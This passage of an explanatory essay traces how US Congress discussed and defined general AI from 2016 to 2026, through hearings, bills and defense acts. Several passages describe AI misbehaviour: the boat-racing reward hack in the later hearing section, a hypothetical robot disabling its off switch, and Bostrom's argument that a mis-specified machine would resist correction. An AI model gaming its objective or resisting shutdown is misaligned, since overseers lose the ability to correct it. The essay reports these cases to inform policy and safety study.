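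### What the witnesses had written

The three witnesses had more to say about general AI and safety in their written testimony than in their answers to Cruz.

Brockman wrote that "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." This is hard to reconcile with his remark that general AI might be a century away, unless he was talking about two different things. In the testimony, he defined general systems as ones with "suites of different capabilities" that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. That is a much lower standard than matching people across most intellectual tasks. A program that booked flights, wrote letters and found another route when an airport closed might meet it while being far less capable than an ordinary adult.

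A senator who read the written testimony could therefore have concluded that general AI was already arriving, while one who only listened might have thought it was a matter for the next generation. A question about definitions would have cleared up the confusion.

Brockman also asked the government to measure progress in AI. He noted that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades", and argued that objective measures would help officials distinguish real advances from hype. Researchers usually tested AI systems on fixed sets of data, such as photographs for checking whether a program recognizes a dog. He thought this would not work for systems that act in the world. A household robot can't be tested this way, for example, because its actions change what it has to deal with next.

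He proposed public competitions instead, and gave two examples of how quickly they could reveal progress. In 2004, DARPA held a race for self-driving cars on a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams completed an urban course. In 2010, researchers at Stanford started ImageNet, an image recognition contest designed to be too hard for existing systems. Two years later, a team won it with a neural network, software loosely modeled on brain cells, and set off the AI boom that the hearing was about.

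These examples are a good reason to watch the field closely, since a machine can go from hopeless to competent in a few years. But Brockman also liked competitions because they "provoke research breakthroughs", so a contest in general abilities would both help the government anticipate general AI and speed up its development. Faster development would better address worries about China than worries about Skynet. Brockman's other proposal, which did not have this drawback, was for the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive. He also endorsed the White House recommendation that a federal subcommittee meet companies to track the technology, and suggested that the companies could learn from these meetings what to monitor in their own work.

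Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest account of what could go wrong. He wrote that learning systems might take "costly, unintended actions" if, for example, an attacker interfered with part of a system or the system failed to consider some of the actions that mattered. He also mentioned fears that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He presented all of these as subjects for research.

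Horvitz also described the available tools. Engineers can use verification to prove that a program will stay within certain limits, by analyzing it in advance or checking it as it runs. Methods from control engineering can keep the chance of failure below a chosen level. Engineers can also borrow failsafe designs from other fields so that machines break down harmlessly. Horvitz acknowledged that the control methods guarantee safety only if their assumptions hold, and that a system that works in the laboratory may encounter unanticipated situations outside it.

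Self-modification makes this harder because a proof about a program covers the version that somebody checked, and may not apply once the program has changed itself. Moore (2016) made a related point in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, writing that traditional verification was not fully suited to systems that learn and keep improving. He called for "a science of safety, dependability, and trust for AI systems", with investment in new methods and places to test them. He presented this as part of the federal research effort, making it the most direct request for safety research in the three statements.

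Horvitz and Brockman both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that OpenAI had helped to write. It was a much better basis for discussing loss of control than *The Terminator*, because the imaginary cleaning robot in the paper causes trouble without any malice. There is no sign in the press accounts that a senator brought up the paper.

Moore's "idiot savants" remark was about current systems. His written testimony also addressed where the technology might lead, saying that deep learning, in which software forms its own abstractions from large amounts of data, "creates the potential for advancing beyond narrow AI". The written statement mattered more for policy. The White House thought general AI was far off mainly because each narrow application had seemed to need its own methods. Moore was pointing to a single family of methods that might get past this obstacle, and Horvitz reported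 that it was already improving speech recognition, image recognition and language understanding. This weakened the White House's main argument, though it did not prove that general AI was near.

### What the senators took up

According to CRA, the witnesses agreed that AI posed no imminent threat and that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Horvitz said it was useful to imagine the bad things that could happen in order to prevent them, and that "the things we do today are really important". Moore added that ethics and responsibility were already a key part of AI teaching at Carnegie Mellon.

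The senators mostly accepted the reassurance. CRA said the hearing's recurring theme was how to encourage innovation, and that members were particularly interested in removing obstacles to it. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the full committee, asked how the country could win the "talent war" for AI experts, which Moore had said kept him awake at night. Members also observed that technology moved faster than policy and that it might be time to study the policies, but CRA reported this as part of their interest in getting AI adopted rather than in controlling it.

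Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, also cited Musk, but for a different prediction. Nelson said Musk expected robots to take so many jobs that people would have to depend on the government for a living. Narrow AI could cause job losses on that scale, so the remark does not count as a mention of general AI.

Some of the more immediate topics overlapped with control. The Register reported concerns that AI systems were black boxes whose decisions were "opaque to human beings". This opacity makes it hard to tell whether a bank's software refused a loan fairly, and it would also make a more capable system harder to control, because its operator couldn't see what it was about to do. Research on the first problem might help with the second.

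The witnesses made it easy for the senators to accept the reassurance that there was "no imminent threat" and do nothing more. The advice to "start now" was not a request for a particular law. Moore's call for safety research was one of many funding needs he listed, and Brockman addressed his requests for monitoring to the government in general.

The subcommittee was a good place to act on Brockman's request. It was responsible for standards and measurement, and it oversaw the White House science office, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*. The committee knew about the White House report, since its *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* mentioned the report's 23 recommendations. Cruz could have asked the science office to send his subcommittee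 whatever the administration learned by watching for milestones towards general AI. That would not have required a new law or a belief that AI would turn against humans.

Monitoring published papers for signs of general AI also depended on companies continuing to publish as the technology became more valuable. Brockman told the senators, "The biggest risk is that we lose the openness we have", according to The Register. In his testimony, he wrote that industry laboratories were publishing everything they discovered but keeping the details of their products private. The Register was more skeptical, noting that Apple had published no papers and that nobody outside IBM could read how its Watson system worked.

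The timing was also poor. The sitting Congress had about five weeks left, so any bill that came out of the hearing would almost certainly have died. Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks earlier, and the officials who had promised to watch for milestones were about to leave office. Cruz had said he was confident this would not be the last hearing on AI, and Brockman testified again in June 2018, as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records.

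## How a 2017 bill defined general AI and later texts left it out

On December 12, 2017, a year after Cruz's hearing, members of both chambers introduced a bill that defined artificial general intelligence. Its Senate sponsors were Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts. John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, introduced it in the House with Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas, and five other Democrats.

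The bill's sponsors called it the FUTURE of AI Act, where FUTURE stands for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution". It would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce. The sponsors' announcement, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2017), emphasized the economic opportunities of AI.

The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "notional future artificial intelligence system". Such a system would show "apparently intelligent behavior" and would match or surpass "a person" across "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

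### What depended on the term

Only one duty in the bill mentioned general AI. The committee was to advise the secretary on the development of both general and narrow AI, including ten listed subjects, from competitiveness to rural communities. It also had to study a second list of subjects, such as jobs, bias and privacy. Neither list mentioned general AI, superhuman AI or loss of control. The committee could have met its duty on general AI with a paragraph saying that it was a long way off. It could also have studied the subject in much more depth, because the second list ended with any other matters the committee considered appropriate.

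The bill improved on the White House's 2016 plan, which called for a federal subcommittee to watch for milestones towards general AI and report to the administration. The new committee would have reported to Congress as well, within 540 days of the bill becoming law.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the definition was worth having. The law firm Blank Rome's *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence* presumed that future laws would treat general and narrow AI differently. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, another legal commentary, called the distinction "nice but unnecessary", since the bill itself described general AI as notional. Blank Rome had the better argument, because it is easier to agree on a definition before anybody's product depends on it, though this works only if the definition is good enough to use later.

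### Taking the definition apart

Most of the wording evidently came from the White House report. The bill's definition of narrow AI gives the same four examples in the same order. Its definition of general AI differs mainly at the end, where the National Science and Technology Council's version mentions only cognitive tasks.

The phrase "notional future" is odd in a law, though it was harmless in a report describing the state of the field. Read literally, it means that no real machine could ever meet the definition, because a system stops being notional once someone builds it. The sponsors presumably meant only that no such system existed in 2017.

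The phrase "apparently intelligent behavior" is more useful because it makes the test depend on what a system does, so nobody has to settle whether it is conscious or really understands anything.

The comparison with "a person" is vague because people's abilities vary widely, from a six-year-old's to a Nobel laureate's. The council's definition had the same problem, but the bill made it worse by adding emotional and social behaviors. It is fairly clear what it means to be better than someone at algebra, but much less clear what it means to be more advanced at consoling someone or controlling one's temper.

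The additions also made the definition stricter in a way that had little to do with danger. A system that outdid every chemist and hacker in the country but was very bad at comforting people would not have counted as general AI under the bill. By Bostrom's argument, it could still have been very hard to control. OpenAI's own definition, which concerned economically valuable work, was closer to what would make such a system matter.

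The bill's definition of general AI did not include physical action, although its definition of ordinary AI did. A program without a body could therefore qualify as general AI. Researchers had suggested a housecleaning robot to the White House as a milestone, but the robot's ability to clean would not have counted toward meeting the bill's definition.

Suppose someone applied the definition to a leading language model of late 2026. The model writes software and proves new theorems, which is more than most people can do. It can also write a kind letter to a grieving friend and negotiate competently. But it sometimes misreads a picture that a child could describe, and it has never had to maintain a friendship for ten years. Readers who took "the range" to mean most kinds of behavior would probably say the model qualifies, but those who took it to mean every kind would say it doesn't. A usable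 test would have to list the tasks, specify which people to compare the model with, and set a pass mark.

The bill did not give anyone the job of deciding whether a system met the definition of general AI. The advisory committee came closest, since it could have revised any of the bill's definitions. It would have had 19 voting members, including six from industry, six from civil society and five from universities or research. It could have held hearings and received evidence, but the bill did not say that it could make a company hand over a model for testing. Private donors could have supplied up to half of the money the committee spent, so a company might have helped pay for a judgment on its own product. The stakes would have been low, however, because meeting the definition had no legal consequences.

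### Section 238 of the 2019 defense act

The 2017 bill's definition of AI outlasted its definitions of general and narrow AI. In March 2018, Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, proposed a commission on AI and national security. Her *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* used a tidied version of the AI definition but dropped the other two. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat from Nevada, used the same version in a Senate bill that May, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. The definition became law that August in section 238 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019.

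Section 238 describes AI in five overlapping ways: systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight or that learn from data; systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities; systems designed to think or act like a human; techniques such as machine learning; and systems designed to act rationally in pursuit of goals.

Section 238 does not mention systems that could pass the Turing test, which the 2017 text had included. It also omits a reference to contexts "not yet contemplated" and a sentence saying that a system could be said to use more AI the more human-like it was at its tasks. The 2017 bill had described systems that think or act like humans, but section 238 describes systems designed to do so, which shifts attention from what a machine achieves to what its makers intended.

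These edits mostly made the text shorter and easier to apply, and there is no sign that anyone meant them to keep general AI out of the law. Section 238 would count both a general AI and a phone translation app as AI, without distinguishing between them.

In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis for the Aspen Institute's technology program, Dalton explains why such a broad definition suited the Pentagon. The department needed a shared vocabulary for a huge bureaucracy, a senior official to oversee its AI work, and grounds for spending billions of dollars on it. A broad definition let many kinds of program qualify. Dalton also criticizes the definition for having no meaningful thresholds, which meant officials could label fairly ordinary software as AI to attract money. A threshold for human-level ability would not have solved this problem, because the doubtful cases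 involved software with the least ability.

Even this definition applied only within section 238. The section also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, and that January the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted that the government still had no official definition. An earlier version (Congressional Research Service, 2018) had quoted the AI definition from the FUTURE bills. The 2019 version quoted section 238 instead, so members who relied on the service for background got the newer wording.

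### The House white paper of September 2018

A month after the defense act became law, two House members published a paper that did distinguish general from narrow AI. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Oversight Committee's information technology subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) drew on three hearings they had held that year. Its title came from the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film, but its chief recommendation was more federal spending on research.

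They described general AI as able to accomplish more than one task and to move between tasks "based on reasoning". This was a far lower standard than the FUTURE bill's. A program that could translate a menu, add up a bill, and work out which task a user needed might meet it. Today's language models clearly would, regardless of their emotional abilities.

Citing testimony by Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Hurd and Kelly wrote that more general systems were "underdeveloped at this time" and that all their examples would concern narrow AI. The four challenges they discussed were jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Malicious use included cyberattacks and faked videos, but in each case the danger came from people using AI. The paper did not consider a system that its own operators could not stop.

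This was a reasonable choice for a short paper on what agencies should do next. But "underdeveloped" describes the state of the technology, not how quickly it might change. Hurd and Kelly praised a Stanford project that tracked progress in AI, and called for common standards and a common taxonomy. They could have asked the people doing that work to watch for general AI too. They also knew that another committee, House Science, was interested in AI, since they listed its June 2018 hearing among the six that Congress had held on the subject.

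### What the 2020 law kept

Cantwell, Young and Markey tried again in May 2020. Their *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* still required an advisory committee to advise on general AI, but it no longer defined the term. Instead, the committee had to study how to define AI, including its narrow and general forms, and the bill quoted the old definitions as material to consider. This change was sensible because the old definition of general AI had many problems.

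The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, required the president to coordinate federal AI research. It defined AI differently, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A House forerunner, introduced by members of the Science Committee in March 2020, already had this language (U.S. Congress, 2020). The wording came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the OECD's original, which has a second sentence about AI systems' varying levels of autonomy. The American law omits that sentence and describes how systems perceive their surroundings and build models of them.

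The drafters evidently had obedient machines in mind when they referred to human-defined objectives, and the phrase is hard to apply to some cases of loss of control. A cleaning robot that disables its off switch is still pursuing the objective its owner gave it, so it is plainly AI under the law. A system that had come to pursue a goal nobody gave it would be a harder case. It would probably still count, because the definition covers what a system can do for people, and the same system could presumably do as it was told.

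The law nevertheless kept the term artificial general intelligence. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires a national advisory committee to make recommendations on 13 subjects, one of which is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". The committee had to report to the president and ten committees of Congress within a year, and at least every three years after that.

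This requirement was more useful than the 2017 definition. Brockman had asked the government in 2016 to measure progress in AI, and now a law required a committee to advise on progress towards general AI and report to Congress. But like the 2003 nanotechnology clause, it was one item in a long list and required nobody to act on the committee's findings. The law also didn't define general AI, so the committee could choose its own standard. General AI might be close by Hurd and Kelly's standard but generations away by the 2017 bill's.

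The plan for the advisory committee probably came partly from the FUTURE bills. The 2020 bill and the law both call for a subcommittee on law enforcement, with nearly the same four topics, and they share much of their language on jobs and legal responsibility. But neither FUTURE bill contains the phrase about progress towards general AI, so it may have had a different author.

### Why the definition disappeared

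None of these texts explains the omission, so the reasons can only be inferred. The most likely explanation for 2018 is that drafters define the words they use, and neither commission bill used the term anywhere else. Stefanik's commission was to study competitiveness, military risks and ethics. Ernst and Cortez Masto added "the evolution of artificial intelligence" and ways of managing it, which was broad enough to include general AI without naming it.

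It is unclear why nobody gave the commission a duty on general AI. The belief that general AI was far off probably contributed, since the White House had said it was at least decades away and played down its relevance to current policy. Embarrassment is also possible, given how much of the discussion had involved the *Terminator* films, but it seems less likely because Cantwell, Young and Markey put the same definition in a bill twice, and the 2020 law used the term when it could easily have been left out.

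The 2020 omission is harder to explain, because that law used the term and a definition was available. The drafters may have been unable to agree on a definition or assumed that a committee of experts would know what the term meant.

### The term's return in defense bills

An unused definition can still matter if legislative staff copy it. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft AI laws, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) found that drafters often copy whole definitions without seeing the assumptions behind them. The handbook calls the defense act's definition of AI the first in Congress, but the FUTURE bill had defined the term four months before the defense bill was introduced.

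In July 2025, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon in *S. 2604* (2025). The defense act that became law that December calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) still requires the committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to assess whether humans could override AI. The act uses section 238's definition of AI, which covers ordinary machine learning, but does not define the AGI that the committee has to plan for.

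In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina, proposed adding the missing definition to section 238 itself. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have covered systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. This standard is higher than the 2017 bill's in one respect, because it compares systems with experts rather than with "a person", but a system could meet it without any skill at comforting people. It also focuses much more closely on the abilities that would make a system dangerous. The amendment would also have required the Pentagon to write its own definitions for different tiers of general AI.

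## The June 2018 House Science hearing on general AI

On June 26, 2018, two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held the fullest discussion of general AI in Congress before ChatGPT. Cruz had raised the subject for a few minutes at a hearing about other things, but general AI was part of this hearing's official purpose. Committee staff wrote in the charter, a briefing paper for members, that the hearing would cover the difference between narrow and general intelligence, research to advance general AI, and its "game-changing potential and implications". The printed record, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), includes the charter, the witnesses' written testimony, and their answers to questions sent afterwards.

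Barbara Comstock, who chaired the research subcommittee, presided at first. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, later took over. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had testified at Cruz's hearing 19 months earlier, was again a witness. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and studies for Congress, also testified. So did Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, worked for Google's cloud business and had cofounded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces high school students from underrepresented groups to AI research. Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but he submitted testimony and answered questions in writing.

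### Comstock's opening statement

Comstock described general AI as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks", according to the House Science Committee transcript. A narrow system might excel at poker but be unable to park a car. She said that general AI was decades away and that it made many people think of films such as *The Terminator*.

After quoting Musk's warnings, she asked whether general AI might one day evolve to the point where "we will lose control over machines of our own creation". She admitted this sounded farfetched but said scientists were discussing it.

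But Comstock did not put it to the witnesses. She moved on to her constituents' "less existential" concerns, such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs, and to two bills she was supporting. When her turn came to question the witnesses, she asked how AI might change education and how universities and companies could work with the government. She had ended her prepared statement by saying she looked forward to hearing about the "dark side" of a future with general AI, but at the hearing she called it the "challenging" side.

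Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the research subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that science fiction was raising difficult questions about a world of humans and intelligent robots. He said Congress would probably have to deal with these questions and needed to be ready. He put them "a little further down the line" than the problem of biased data, and did not say how Congress should prepare.

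### The disagreement about timing

Persons, of the GAO, told the members that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Brockman said it might be in reach sooner than commonly expected. Lipinski noticed the difference and began his questions by asking Brockman whether the GAO was missing something. Nobody had questioned Sherman's experts this way in 2003.

Brockman said he didn't know the GAO's report well enough to criticize it. He complained that people argued about general AI from emotion or intuition instead of looking at trends in data, computing power and algorithms. He said computing power was growing so fast that for the next five years everyone would be "in a fog", unable to make confident projections. He said nobody could rule out general AI arriving in that time, but he did not predict that it would.

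Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical". He said that analyzing huge data sets was much easier to talk about than to do, and that human intelligence was hard to mimic when nobody had really defined or understood it. He was explaining that experts expected AI to augment people rather than replace them when Lipinski, short of time, interrupted to ask about jobs.

The two positions were closer than they sounded, because someone could think general AI was unlikely within 20 years and still consider a one-in-ten chance too high to ignore. Neither witness gave a probability, and Lipinski did not ask for one.

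The GAO also had little evidence for its estimate. Its report drew on published research and a forum of 21 experts in July 2017. Persons wrote in his testimony that "some observers" believed general AI was decades away, but he dropped that qualification when he spoke. After the hearing, he told Comstock in writing that the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI".

Persons's point about defining intelligence was more substantial. Brockman partly answered it in his written testimony. Programmers had once written rules for each problem, but modern AI used neural networks, which learned from examples. On a difficult image recognition test, accuracy had risen from 75 percent in 2011 to about 98 percent in 2017, compared with about 95 percent for people, although nobody had given the networks a definition of a dog. Machines could evidently learn some abilities that their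 makers could not define, but not necessarily all of them. Li wrote that a program in her laboratory had described a picture of a statue of a man on a horse as a man riding a horse.

Carbonell used driving to explain what AI still lacked. Someone who has learned to drive a car can usually drive a small truck after a few awkward moments. But if engineers moved a self-driving car's software into a truck, the truck might crash, because the higher camera would throw off the software's distance estimates and the truck would brake and turn differently. Researchers working on "transfer learning" were trying to make software work out which of its old skills still applied. Carbonell called this a small but important step towards general AI. He also called the belief that AI is impossible a common myth, and predicted that skeptics would keep raising their standards as machines passed harder tests.

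### The argument from computing power

Brockman based his case mainly on "compute", the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. He said the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold in all. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, it would have grown only 12-fold.

These figures are consistent with each other. A 300,000-fold increase is slightly more than 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at three and a half months each. Moore's law would allow about three and a half doublings in the same period, or a 12-fold increase. Brockman was wrong about the length of time, saying in both his written testimony and his reply to Lipinski that the growth had taken six years. Six full years at that pace would have produced about a 1.5-million-fold increase.

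The numbers came from a study OpenAI had published the month before. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compares well-known systems, from a 2012 image recognition program to a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Where they could, the researchers counted the calculations each system needed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. They measured the results in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. For AlexNet, the image program, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058.

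The researchers aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Even if their starting estimate had been too low by a factor of three and their final estimate too high by the same factor, compute would still have grown more than 30,000-fold.

OpenAI later revised the comparison in ways that strengthened Brockman's point. The summary in its *AI and compute* (2018) gives a doubling time of 3.4 months and uses a two-year doubling for Moore's law, which reduces the 12-fold figure to sevenfold. When the researchers extended the data back to 1959, they found that the rapid growth was new, since compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012.

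Brockman's forecast had less support than his measurements. He told the members that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years using only proven hardware. The study's claim was more cautious, that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term and that cost would eventually limit it. The study estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. At its rough rate of tenfold growth a year, compute would grow another 100,000-fold in five years. If developers had achieved this just by buying more chips, a $5 million system would have become a $500 billion one, costing half of what the study said the world spent on hardware each year. Even if chips had become ten times cheaper, it would have cost $50 billion.

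The growth did slow. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of computation to train, only about twice as much as the 2017 Go program. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest training runs of mid-2020 would have used several hundred times as much as that program.

This counts against Brockman's forecast but not his warning. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write stories without separate training for each task, so AI had become much more general with far less compute than he expected. The main gap in his argument was that nobody knew how much compute general AI would need. Brockman acknowledged this, calling it an open question whether more compute and better algorithms would be enough.

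He also mentioned, in one sentence, a neural network trained on 7,000 books, but no member asked about it. The network was the first of OpenAI's GPT models, the series that led to ChatGPT.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, engaged with the compute argument more than any other member. He had used neural networks in the 1990s to sort the results of physics experiments, and had recently worked through part of a tutorial on modern AI software during a government shutdown. He said the algorithms had not changed much, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", so there would be a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas. He did not say whether that leap might lead to general AI.

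### Weber on definitions and dominance

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Weber read the definition aloud and asked what "most economically valuable work" meant. Brockman said the field had not agreed on a definition. He gave starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites as examples, so he evidently meant to include physical work.

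This definition does not require emotional skills, unlike the FUTURE bill's. The word "autonomous" is also useful for thinking about loss of control, since a system that works alone for weeks has more opportunity to go wrong than one that waits for instructions after every step. But "most" is ambiguous. Software that did all desk work better than people but could not repair a pipe or bathe a patient might meet the definition if "most" is measured by total wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

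Weber's next questions did not fit the definition he had just read. He asked how to train people for the jobs that AI would create, and whether those jobs would be worth the transformation. All three witnesses agreed that they would. Persons gave the example of tollbooth collectors, whom electronic tolls had freed to do other things. But an electronic toll can only collect tolls, while a system that outperformed people at most paid work would probably outperform them at most of the new jobs too. Brockman had asked in his written testimony what people would do with their time as work took up less of their lives, but he did not bring this up with Weber.

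Weber finished by asking the witnesses whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a really bad spot competitively, and all three said yes. Lamar Smith, the full committee's chairman, had already quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world.

Brockman's one-word answer left out a serious reservation in his written testimony. He had written that a military arms race would put pressure on countries to deploy general AI before checking that it was safe, and that an adversarial climate made a good outcome less likely. OpenAI's charter also committed it to help, rather than compete with, another safety-conscious project that was close to building general AI. Members who had not read his testimony heard only a brief reference to avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

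### Doomsday scenarios

In his opening remarks, Brockman had said that the core danger of general AI was rapid change. One possible cause was "machines pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator". For example, a traffic system told to minimize the time that cars spend waiting at lights could do so by never letting pedestrians cross. Engineers could easily correct a traffic system, but Brockman wrote that general AI might put people in an undesirable situation before they realized where they were heading. He also warned that attackers might take over AI systems and that an economy might grow out of control "for its own sake". Bostrom had gone further, arguing that a machine with a badly chosen goal would have reason to resist correction.

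Marc Veasey of Texas, the energy subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how seriously to take the "doomsday-like comparisons" about AI. Brockman compared imagining general AI to imagining the internet in the late 1950s. He said nobody then would have understood a description of Uber, and engineers would still have forgotten to build in security. The internet had taken about 60 years to develop, he said, but general AI might develop much faster. He considered it a real risk that the technology "just wasn't built in a safe way", and said people should start thinking about this immediately.

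Persons agreed, but warned against letting science fiction exaggerate what the technology could do. He preferred to look at risks in context, since automated vehicles pose different risks from financial software. This is sensible advice for regulating existing products, but it is harder to apply to a general system, which could work in both fields and many others.

The discussion then moved from the safety of AI systems to their deliberate misuse. Veasey asked about a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had helped to write, and Brockman described hackers taking control of a fleet of self-driving cars.

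Li returned to Veasey's phrase later, when Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about diversity among AI developers. If the technology's leaders and practitioners lacked diversity in 20 years, Li said, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She gave examples of existing harm, such as face recognition that worked best on white men, and of potential harm, such as biased loan decisions. This answered Esty well but did not address Veasey's concern. A more diverse team might notice more of the ways a machine's goal could go wrong, but it would still need a way to stop the machine.

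Esty had introduced her question by saying that for her and her colleagues the issue was "more about that general AI", and that Brockman's figures made Moore's law look puny. She compared AI with the gene-editing technique CRISPR and asked whether AI needed centers where ethicists and technologists could work together. Li supported the idea. Brockman said that decisions about ethics should not be "in the hands solely of people like me".

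### How many members raised general AI

Twelve members questioned the witnesses. In the table below, a member counts as having raised general AI if they referred to human-level AI, superhuman AI or loss of control, by name or description, during their own questioning time. Opening statements and written questions do not count.

| Member | Main subjects | Raised general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Comstock (R) | Education, work with universities and industry | No |
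| Lipinski (D) | Timing of general AI, jobs | Yes |
| Weber (R) | Definition of general AI, jobs, competitiveness | Yes |
| Veasey (D) | Doomsday scenarios, malicious use | Borderline |
| Rohrabacher (R) | Jobs, dangerous work | No |
| Bonamici (D) | Research partnerships, skills, ethics | No |
| Lesko (R) | Rival countries, espionage | No |
| Esty (D) | Diversity, ethics | Yes |
| McNerney (D) | A new agency, measuring progress, the electric grid | No |
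| Palmer (R) | Cybercrime, space, recruiting experts | No |
| Tonko (D) | Support for universities | No |
| Foster (D) | Computing power, technical advice for Congress | No |

The total is three out of twelve, or four counting Veasey, who did not explain what kind of doomsday he meant. Dana Rohrabacher, who had teased Sherman about *The Terminator* in 2005, asked about machines that perform better than people in high-level jobs. His question does not count, because a narrow system could do one such job, for instance by reading X-rays better than a radiologist.

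Only Lipinski asked about the prospects for general AI. Weber asked what the term meant, and Esty mentioned it while introducing other questions. Nobody asked the witnesses how people would correct or stop a machine that had gone wrong, although Comstock had raised the possibility in the first few minutes and the question was well within the hearing's charter.

### The written questions

In written questions after the hearing, members asked the witnesses more about general AI. Comstock asked all four for the most effective way to advance it, and whether government, industry or universities should do the research. She also asked Persons and Brockman how individuals or countries might use it in a physical attack or a cyberattack, and whether the damage could exceed that of well-known data breaches. She did not ask how to keep control of it.

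Carbonell recommended solving the separate components of intelligence and gradually combining them, which he thought would leave "ample time to weigh the ethical implications". Brockman recommended combining industry's resources with the intellectual environment of universities and the flexibility of a startup. He also said that any institution developing advanced AI should put safety first and share the benefits widely, and that OpenAI was built that way.

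Li cautioned against focusing on general AI. She wrote that researchers disagreed on whether the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary, or even made sense, and that existing AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and health care. The witnesses' differing definitions supported her point about the distinction, but the lack of a clear distinction does not make more capable systems easier to control.

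Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who had not spoken at the hearing, sent questions and a document about three projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One was Norman, an AI that researchers had trained on captions from videos of people dying. When shown inkblots, it described violent scenes. Dunn also included warnings from Musk and Hawking, and introduced them as opponents of AI development. The quotations do not support this. Musk had urged caution, and Hawking had said that AI could be either the best or the worst event in the history of civilization.

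Dunn asked whether anyone could guarantee that there would be no "psychopath" AIs. Carbonell called Norman a "publicity stunt" and said that the only protection was to train systems on mostly true and balanced information. Brockman took the experiment more seriously. He said it showed how much a system depends on its training data, but not that AI might develop psychopathic traits on its own.

Dunn also asked, "Will we create an algorithm that will override data input?" The question was so unclear that the witnesses answered different questions. Carbonell took it to mean a system that follows fixed rules regardless of what it learns, like the robots in science fiction, and said yes. He was working on this because neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when they receive a lot of new data. Persons replied that the GAO had not addressed the issue, and Li advised caution about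 speculation.

Brockman's answer was the most useful account of a control problem in the record. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score, and the researchers assumed that it would learn to finish the race quickly. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. This scored points in a way its designers had not intended, because they had not put "the spirit of the game" into its goal.

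This was a real example of the mis-specified goals Brockman had mentioned at the hearing, and members could have understood it without knowing any computer science. It would have given them a concrete case to discuss when Comstock raised the question of control, but it appeared only in a written answer to a member who had asked about something else.

### Technical capacity and the request to measure progress

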